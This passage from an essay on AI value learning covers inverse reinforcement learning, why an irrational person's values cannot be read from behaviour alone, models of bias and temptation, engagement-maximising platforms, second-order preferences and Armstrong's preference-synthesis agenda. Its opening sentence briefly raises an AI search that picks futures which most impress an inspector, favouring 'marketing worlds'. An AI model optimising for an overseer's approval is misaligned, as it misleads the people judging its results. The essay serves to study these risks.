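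A search through possible futures makes this problem much larger, because without a common scale, an enormous number of futures may have no clear superior. The search still needs a rule for choosing among them, and a rule that picks the future that most impresses an inspector will favour marketing worlds.

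## Can an irrational person's values be inferred from their choices?

The methods for repairing Ruth's cycle assumed that the strengths of her preferences were known, but an observer sees only what she does. The observer has to work out both what she wants and how good she is at getting it.

AI researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward for each action in each situation, and a computer looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. The usual methods assume that people choose well, apart from random slips.

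Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits more than one reward function. For example, doubling every reward leaves the person's choices unchanged. Observing the person in different environments reduces other ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a proof that observing someone in sufficiently varied environments can yield a reward function that works in new ones, even if the observer never determines it completely.

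In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified a worse ambiguity that arises when the person may be irrational. No amount of observation is guaranteed to remove it.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward *R*, which is what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and lapses. If π is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, a planner and reward explain it when

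*p*(*R*) = π.

To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows π perfectly.

Suppose Ruth faces only two situations. She writes in the morning and uses her phone at night. At least four pairs explain this.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses well in the morning but gives in to temptation at night | Writing is always better |
| Always picks the best option | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else |
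| Always picks the worst option | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else |
| Does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

All four make identical predictions, but a machine designed to help Ruth would act differently depending on which one it used. It would hide her phone at night under the first, hand it to her under the second, try to prevent everything she does under the third, and have no reason to do anything under the fourth.

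The last planner also shows that any reward can fit Ruth's behaviour. It ignores the reward, so it would still produce that behaviour if we replaced the zeros with a reward for collecting stamps.

A machine that can't rule out any reward can't guarantee that its plan is close to the best. Suppose that under some reward *R* the best plan is worth *M*, the worst is worth *m*, and the machine's plan is worth *V*, so the machine falls short of the best by *M* − *V*. If the true reward is −*R*, the best plan is worth −*m* and the machine's is worth −*V*, so it falls short by *V* − *m*. These two shortfalls add up to *M* − *m*, the largest shortfall possible under either reward, so at least one of them must be half of it or more. Whatever plan the machine chooses, some reward that fits Ruth's behaviour therefore gives it at least half the largest possible shortfall.

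### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't favour the first explanation of Ruth over the strange ones if the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program (the lowest Kolmogorov complexity).

Running the planner on the reward produces π, so any pair that explains Ruth's behaviour also generates it and can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that generates the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the last three pairs in the table. The second, for example, needs only the instructions "give 1 for whatever Ruth does" and "pick the option with the highest number". These strange pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, at least in a programming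 language that can express these instructions briefly.

The sensible pair probably needs more information, because it has to specify exactly how irrational Ruth is in every situation. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of such a person must include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also include answers to questions people disagree about, since judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

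This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. A critic objected that a complicated pair could still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. If Ruth's brain pursues goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both the goals and the planner. The critic added that the argument would also undermine physics, because someone could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists every event.

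Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, and that with unlimited data and reasoning they could do so completely. Someone who could predict everything Ruth would ever do would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes. The critic is right that the paper doesn't prove the sensible pair is more complex. But even if the sensible pair were the simplest, it would be only a few lines of code shorter than the strange pairs, which is little reason to trust it with a person's future.

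A second part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the sensible pair and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. So simplicity barely distinguishes what Ruth wants from the opposite.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

To choose between the pairs, an observer must assume which features of a person count as values and which as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and behaviour alone can't justify them.

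Armstrong gives an example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. A machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then keeps pressing a different button. The outsider may have overridden what the machine wants, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it enjoys. We know the machine's entire program, but we can't tell from it which of these happened. Ruth's phone acts like the switch. It may be tempting her away from what she values, giving her a break from a duty she never really wanted, or changing what would be good for her that night.

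The most natural objection is that people work out what others want all the time. *Is my result wrong?* accepts this and explains it by a shared ability to empathise. People interpret one another's behaviour, and their own, in similar ways, so Ruth's friends can often describe her wishes in terms she would accept. On this account, people make the same normative assumptions without noticing. A programmer who builds a clickbait detector relies on these assumptions to decide which headlines people click on without really wanting to read the article.

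These shared judgements work in familiar situations, but they differ somewhat between cultures and may fail for very unfamiliar minds or ways of living. They are therefore a poor guide to the futures that a powerful search might find, since a marketing world could be unlike any situation in which people's sense of one another developed.

Another objection is that a few obvious assumptions might be enough to infer a person's values. A commenter on Armstrong's post described using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm. If we assume this choice was sensible, it counts against the reversed reward, and each further example would rule out many more rewards. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reward is easy to exclude, but expected so many others to remain that the programmer would end up specifying the right one by hand.

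Another commenter proposed requiring a simple reward and a planner that is good at achieving it, but then noticed that this tends to pick out things useful for almost any goal. The method might identify money and sleep as Ruth's values and miss the novel. The commenter who gave the sandwich example still thought that enough examples might solve the problem, and neither side tested the idea.

A third critic argued that the same reasoning would imply that computers have no files, because a complete physical description of a computer does not include any. Files are a useful summary of what the machine does, and values may be a similar summary of people. This is a good reason not to conclude that values are unreal. But the critic also needed an assumption to define values, for example that people's actions serve their values better than most alternatives would, and it is disputed whether that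 is true of Ruth at night.

If values are partly a summary, the choice of assumptions may partly determine what those values are. *Learning values, or defining them?* contrasts measuring the Earth with asking who won a football match when everyone knows the relevant facts and there is still no answer to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject the idea that people are fundamentally approximate maximisers of their preferences. If they are right, any planner and reward would be at most a convenient description.

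### Donuts, temptation and closed noodle shops

The impossibility result does not rule out methods that state their assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already presented one. The method allows for two kinds of error. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed shop is open, and they can make plans they later abandon.

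Hyperbolic discounting can model abandoned plans. It divides the value of a reward *d* steps in the future by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and a step of one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which has a discounted value of $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are about $3.44 and $3.23. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

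Alice, one of the simulated people, heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donuts give her 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the café gives her 4 on arrival and 8 a step later. The shop is four steps away and the café is two steps beyond it. With *k* = 1, she would see the following values.

| | Donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
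| From the start | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 | 4/7 + 8/8 ≈ 1.6 |
| At the shop door | 10 − 6/2 = 7 | 4/3 + 8/4 ≈ 3.3 |

Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee the change. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she knows what she would do at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour adds two steps, the café is still worth about 1.2 to her from the start, more than the 1 she would get from the donuts.

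To infer preferences with this model, Evans and colleagues considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type (naive, sophisticated or consistent), and used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each was given the route. Alice's route suggests either that she acts very randomly or that she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

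Evans and colleagues then compared the results with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker preferred the café gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people without that evidence explained a route in their own words. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same in their answers and in the model's results, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both.

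The third experiment is the clearest example of what we miss when we assume people are rational. The walker ate at the donut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. Under a model that did not allow for changes of mind, these choices implied a preference for donuts, and the detour could only be a random slip. The full model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because the detour makes sense only for someone avoiding a temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café.

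That is a narrow majority, and with a margin of error of seven points it could be an even split. The walkers were also simulated, so the experiment tested whether the model's inferences matched those of onlookers, not whether they matched any real person's values. Shared assumptions would produce such a match even if they were wrong. The model is built on the assumption that the patient view of the café is the true one and the view from the shop door is a distortion. Most people would probably accept that about donuts, but the three routes don't establish it.

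### When the model of error is wrong

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated people because they can't check the answer against a real person's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with many biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer who treated these biases as random slips could infer the reward less accurately than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess.

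A short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a bigger one. An observer who assumes the person plans well but makes random mistakes will conclude that they value the small reward nearly as much as the big one. Observers who identified the right kind of bias often inferred the person's values much more accurately, even when they got the bias's strength wrong.

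A bias can even help an observer infer someone's values, if the observer understands it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the observer assigned the true reward a probability of only about 25%, no better than guessing. When drivers planned three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, and the probability assigned to the true reward typically rose to about 50%. Similarly, an observer would learn more about Ruth's values from seeing her struggle with her phone than from seeing her spend the evening somewhere without one, but only if the observer recognised the struggle.

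Even a slightly wrong model of a person's errors can lead to badly wrong inferences about their values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this for tasks where actions vary continuously, like steering, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. However small the error in the model, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice.

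Under a further condition, they proved that the expected squared error is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily.

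Roughly, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Beth's choices violate this condition. If donuts give her a reward of only 5 on arrival, she can resist them and takes the short route to the café. At 10 she takes the detour, and at 15 she takes the short route again, this time for the donuts. So the guarantee can fail for people who know their own weaknesses and plan around them.

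In a more general analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only people who meet their condition.

Checking predictions won't reliably expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model can predict observations accurately and still be wrong about the hidden quantities behind them, which is also true of all four explanations of Ruth. Learning people's biases from data instead of assuming them has also proved difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning the planner could beat a wrong assumption, but that the approximations needed to learn it reduced accuracy by more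 than the learning improved it.

### Newer models of human error

Recent work mostly adds kinds of error that earlier models left out. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational choices by imperfect memory. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how their surroundings work, and its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic cases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows people to look further ahead in some situations than in others, so it could describe someone who plans well in the morning and badly at night.

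*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who can't attend to everything at once. Someone watching for traffic cones may drive over a patch of ice without noticing it. A standard method assumes drivers see everything, but it can still fit this behaviour by supposing that they enjoy driving on ice.

The observer may also lack information that the person has. A doctor may choose a treatment because of how a patient looks, which the medical records don't show, and a method that uses only the records will treat a good decision as a mistake. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest change to the records that would make the doctor's choices look optimal. If Ruth picked up her phone because a friend was in trouble, an observer who didn't know about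 the friend would wrongly call it a lapse.

People also change as they learn, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that even the earlier methods that allowed for biases assumed fixed behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines a related difficulty, that different beliefs about the world can explain the same past behaviour but lead to different actions in new circumstances.

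These methods make inference more accurate when people err in the ways the methods describe. But each one assumes that forgetting, inattention or short-sightedness is an error rather than something the person values, so the 2017 result still applies to all of them.

### Users who can't stop scrolling

A well-meaning organisation can still do harm if its model of people's errors is wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. A guest who had finished a bowl of salad would probably have welcomed a refill.

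In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side decides whether to visit the platform. After each post, the impulsive side wants another with probability *p* and then takes it automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. It keeps getting something out of the posts with probability *q* each time, and once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. If a post is worth *v* on average before then, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth *W*, the expected benefit and number of posts for someone who visits are

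benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

posts = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the user wants to be there and the second covers the time when they can't stop. Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform makes its posts steadily harder to resist.

| Chance that the impulsive side wants another post | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
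|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | The user stops visiting | 0 |

A platform that judged its success by the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the value of *p* that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit. Longer visits can also be a good sign. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to about 0.89, the user again sees nine posts, but the benefit is 9 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from the length of a visit which of these has happened.

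Posts that are harder to resist may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises by 0.8*p* in this example, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6, at *p* = 0.5, and then falls to zero while visits keep getting longer. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they optimised a chatbot for an imperfect measure of quality, but here the measure is wrong because it counts impulses as wishes.

The model is theoretical, and it takes the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is another normative assumption. It does suggest that deleting an app is better evidence of what someone wants than hours of scrolling, because the thoughtful side decides whether to visit. By the same reasoning, Ruth leaving her phone with a neighbour would be better evidence than anything she does with it at midnight. But real people also open apps on impulse and delete them in a temper, so the observer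 still has to judge which side made each choice.

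## What weight should people's opinions about their own inconsistencies carry?

An observer who can't tell Ruth's values from her errors by watching her could ask her. Her opinion about her late-night scrolling might supply the normative assumption that the observer can't get from her behaviour. But people can take at least three attitudes to an inconsistency, and each requires a different model.

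Ruth might think her inconsistency is a mistake. If she had never noticed that her preferences form a cycle, she might change one as soon as somebody pointed it out. She might instead think it is a temptation, in which case she already knows about the conflict and a reminder won't help. Or she might find it acceptable, as people usually do when their favourite film depends on their mood.

| Ruth's attitude | Suitable model | What would help her |
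|---|---|---|
| It is a mistake | One consistent ranking, plus errors | Pointing out the conflict |
| It is a temptation | Two competing rankings, one of which she disowns | Keeping the phone out of reach |
| It is acceptable | A ranking that varies with time or mood | Nothing |

She might behave exactly the same way in all three cases. A program with the wrong model of her would lecture her about a conflict she already knows well, or hide a phone she is happy to use.

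*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes two ways such conflicts arise. People may alternate between preferences that belong to different roles or goals, or experience may gradually change a single preference. In either case, they may or may not identify with the resulting preference. Ruth might scroll because she is tired of being a novelist for the day, or because years of phone use have changed what she enjoys, and she could disown either preference.

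### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of these attitudes in 1971. A first-order desire is for something like a drug or a walk, while a second-order desire is about another desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but not want the craving to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in favour of it.

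Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that he illustrates the idea with three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates the craving and struggles against it, the willing addict is glad of it, and the wanton addict doesn't care which desire wins. According to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt, the unwilling addict's will is not free because it isn't the will the addict wants to have.

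In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey put the idea into the notation of decision theory. If ≻ means "is preferred to", a reluctant smoker's preferences are

smoking ≻ abstaining

(abstaining ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ abstaining).

These lines don't contradict each other, because the first compares actions and the second compares states of mind. The same notation covers wishes about other people. Ji's *Preference over preferences* gives the example of a parent who wishes that a child preferred homework to television.

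The economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that people can also rank whole rankings, and called the result a meta-ranking. Ruth's three options have six possible rankings. She might most want to be someone who ranks writing first, then friends, then the phone, and least want to be someone who ranks the phone first. A helper can learn more from a meta-ranking than from a single complaint about the phone, because it shows which improvement Ruth would welcome if she can't have her ideal. A meta-ranking may still contain conflicts, for example if Ruth wishes to be more disciplined every Sunday and more relaxed every Friday.

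### Does the higher desire have authority?

Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, so to add them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Ruth wants to use her phone and also wants not to have that desire. Calling her wish not to have it "second-order" doesn't explain why it should override the desire to use the phone.

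A person's wish to have different preferences should sometimes carry less weight than the preferences they already have. Someone whose parents thought novels were a waste of time may love reading them and wish they didn't. A good friend would probably tell them to keep the novels and drop the wish. People may also report a wish because it sounds respectable, so "I'd like to want to exercise" may be better evidence of what their neighbours admire than of what they want.

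A second-order desire might get its authority from the person's endorsement of it. But this endorsement looks like a third-order desire, which would need a fourth-order desire to support it, and so on. Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. That seems too easy, since people can be decisive for bad reasons. In 1987 he offered a better reply, comparing the problem to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once they are confident that another check would give the same answer. The comparison works well for people whose confidence is justified, but it helps Ruth less because she doubts her own judgement.

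Jeffrey's notation also has a problem. On some plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences they already have. For example, if preferences matter only because of the choices they lead to, and Ruth really thinks scrolling is better than writing tonight, then a preference for writing would lead her to choose the option she thinks is worse. Her wish to prefer writing makes sense if she cares about more than tonight's choice, or if the preference that moves her differs from her considered judgement.

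Watson's view relies on that last possibility. He distinguished what people want from what they value, meaning what they judge to be worth doing. On this view, Ruth judges that finishing her novel is worth more than an evening of scrolling, so she disowns the phone preference. The authority comes from her reasons, which other people can examine. If she says that scrolling leaves her miserable the next day, she can check this by keeping a diary.

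*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences do not trump first-order preferences and matter only for actions that change or maintain first-order preferences. Ruth's wish would count when she decides whether to take a course on breaking phone habits, but not when she decides whether to pick up the phone tonight. This distinction is hard to apply to habits, because picking up the phone tonight may make her want it a little more tomorrow.

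These arguments suggest that a model should treat Ruth's opinion as strong evidence, but not as decisive. The opinion deserves more weight if she holds it in several moods, including when the phone is in her hand, and if her reasons for it prove sound when checked.

### How much do people want to be consistent?

Armstrong thinks the wish to be consistent is itself a meta-preference, which may be stronger in some people than in others. In one warning against cyclic preferences, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Armstrong answers that a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep travelling between them.

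In another of Armstrong's examples, someone wants a certain amount of company each week, no more and no less. A model could treat this as an error and replace it with a simple liking or dislike for company. It could accept it as a real preference about a weekly average. Or it could treat company as a means to something else, such as feeling connected, that other things might provide just as well. Armstrong thinks each of these policies goes wrong if a model applies it to everything. Correcting every oddity would leave a person with hardly any preferences, and accepting every oddity would turn each passing mood into a value. Treating everything as a means could lead to giving the person a drug that makes them feel connected but leaves them without friends.

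Armstrong chooses between these policies by looking at the person's meta-preferences. In his own case, what counts as consistent depends on which changes of mood he wants to keep. He wouldn't want to lose the ones that alter his favourite film, though he would like more control over them and might remove some very bad moods entirely.

Ruth's cycle shows how the strength of the wish could matter. Her weakest preference, for the phone over writing, had a strength of 1. Suppose that giving it up would cost her that much, and that we can measure her wish for consistency on the same scale. If that wish has a strength of 2, she should give up the preference for the phone. If it has a strength of 0.5, consistency alone isn't worth the cost. But she also dislikes that particular preference, and if her dislike has a strength of 1, the two together are enough. (Using such strengths to reweight all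 of a person's preferences is a further problem.)

On Armstrong's view, people who don't care about consistency can still go wrong by being inconsistent if they care about the effects. The candidate who paid the dean $60 to end up with the original contract may have no interest in transitivity and still want the money back.

### Savage changes his mind

Experiments can partly answer whether people see their inconsistencies as mistakes. In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed showing people that their choices break a rule and seeing whether they want to change them. If they don't, their choices are rational by their own standards. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) takes this test as its starting point.

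The idea goes back to a 1952 meeting in Paris, where the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some hypothetical choices between lotteries. In a common version of the problem, you draw one of 100 tickets. You first choose between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
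| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect either choice. The other 11 tickets present the same choice both times, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

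Savage broke his own principle when he first answered Allais's problem. He thought again and changed his answer, saying that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, argues that Allais meant the problem as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not just as a report of how people behave. On Mongin's reading, Allais cared more about whether the person was rational than about whether each choice was.

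In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a problem of this kind, then showed each person an argument for the opposite position and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle.

The sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical, but a later replication with 147 paid participants had a similar result. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after participants read an argument. Of the 60 who broke it at first, 32 switched after reading Savage's case, and of the 87 who followed it, 31 switched after reading Allais's. The violations also became more systematic. The two kinds were about equally common at first, but afterwards 50 people made Allais's pair of choices and only 11 made the opposite pair.

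### Following a rule or keeping a choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found more support for Savage with a different method. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity. Participants could let a rule make a paid decision for them or make it themselves. About 85% accepted each rule, while only about 10% accepted opposite rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A".

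The participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave both as they were.

| Rule they had accepted and broken | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
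|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, a relative of Savage's principle | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Some people may have been tired, since in a version where keeping a decision cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. The bottom row is a warning that people sometimes changed their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense.

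That warning mattered in an online experiment on independence with 500 people. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) analysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People were reliably more willing to fit their choices to the real rule than to its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The dinner guest broke the second rule by taking the apple only when there was also an orange. Bayle and colleagues then tested that rule on 451 new participants and found that the effect was real but most violations remained. On average, people who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

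Herweg and colleagues thought the original design favoured the rules. They tested 237 students, did not include absurd rules for comparison, and let the students revise all their choices about a rule at once. They also used lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break the rule. In one example, the columns show what each lottery pays in four possible situations.

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
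|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for the second, so the first is the better choice under a standard rule. But there is a 20% chance that the first will pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret might knowingly choose the second.

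With these changes, only 68% of participants accepted transitivity and 40% accepted the least popular rule. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking a rule they finally rejected, and the rest were mistakes. Intentional violations of transitivity also outnumbered mistaken ones.

The disagreement over transitivity matters most for cycles like Ruth's, and the experiments don't settle it. They suggest that people's opinions depend on whether they see only the rule or also a reason to break it, so a fair method of asking should show them both. The experiments also reveal little about temptation, because no participant was trying to resist choosing a lottery.

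### Seeing and fixing one's own inconsistencies

People can't have an opinion about an inconsistency they haven't noticed. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's moral judgements than in their own.

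The larger experiment tested three explanations. If people were protecting their self-image, having to account for their judgements should have reduced the gap, but it had no effect. People spent longer reviewing others' judgements, but this explained only a small part of the gap. Luptakova and colleagues also found no support for the idea that people see inconsistency in others because they know too little about the reasoning behind others' judgements. The cause is still unclear, but the result suggests that people asked to report their own inconsistencies will miss some that a friend would catch.

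People can still reduce their inconsistencies when they judge the same cases again. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. They then judged the cases again, either separately, side by side, or side by side after seeing their old answers and assessing whether these were consistent.

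| Second round | Inconsistencies reduced | Inconsistencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 56% | 38% |
| Side by side | 68% | 52% |
| Side by side, after assessing their consistency | 66% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together helped, but there was no strong evidence that the explicit question added anything. Some people admitted an inconsistency and left it, while others removed one without admitting it. So what people say about their inconsistencies only imperfectly predicts what they will do about them. Greater consistency also doesn't prove that a judgement has improved, since someone can make two answers match by changing the better one.

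### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Many behavioural economists want to help people without imposing outside values on them. They treat departures from the standard rules of rational choice as mistakes and try to infer what a person would have preferred without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They argue that it assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the same picture as a rational being wrapped in a layer of irrationality.

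Suppose Jane takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. She may simply want whatever she sees first, without having made any error of reasoning, and a version of Jane with perfect information and unlimited intelligence might do the same. So an economist who wants to know which she "really" prefers can't assume that correcting her reasoning would settle it.

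Thoma (2020) finds this critique powerful. The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned all three of its main claims: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that economists have little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. Infante and colleagues replied to Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’*, where they clarified which approach they were attacking and accepted that he doesn't fully endorse it.

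*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be a standard for a person to meet, without any claim that a consistent self already exists inside that person. This answers the psychological objection, but more than one set of preferences can meet the standard. Ruth's attitudes would fit together whether she gave up the phone or the novel.

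Sugden allows one exception, according to *A Critique on Sugden's Use of Self-Control* (Lever, 2021). He accepts that a person has a self-control problem if they feel two conflicting desires in the moment of temptation and would endorse the one they fail to act on. Lever argues that this restates Frankfurt's theory. Sugden thinks such cases are uncommon, partly because few people use devices that restrict their own choices. Lever replies that this overlooks people who never try to resist and people who try and fail, and cites a survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which 70% agreed that they had self-control problems. But a person can agree that they have self-control problems in general without rejecting any particular choice, such as spending an evening on their phone.

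If Ruth still disowns her preference while scrolling, she passes Sugden's test, and even a critic of purification can accept that she needs help with the phone. Jane may have no opinion about whether cake or fruit was the mistake. If she has none, an economist who corrects one of her choices would be relying on their own opinion.

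## How could all of a person's preferences be combined into one model?

Correcting someone's choices without relying on an outsider's opinion requires a way to combine everything the person wants, including what they want to want. Armstrong proposed a method in a 2019 research agenda, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The method has six steps and would produce a single utility function for one person at roughly one time.

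1. Find the person's partial preferences, which are comparisons they make in their own mental models.
2. Give each one a weight for how strongly they hold it.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person has never considered.
4. Find the utility function that best fits the weighted comparisons.
5. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, then fit the function again.
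6. Apply any preferences the person has about the procedure itself.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* points out that the calculation runs from the top down, because the higher-level preferences change how the lower ones are combined. When he published the agenda, Armstrong gave this route at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

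### Comparisons in a person's head

A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, with everything else the same. Someone who thinks "I wish I were rich" is comparing being rich with being poor, without considering the weather or who is president. Ruth's preference for writing over seeing friends is another example.

Since behaviour alone can't show what someone values, Armstrong looks for preferences in processes inside the brain. This is a normative assumption, and he admits that no fact about the universe requires this definition. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. Armstrong's method would record the wishes for happiness and respect, and an AI using it would steer them away from the date if they were wrong about its effects.

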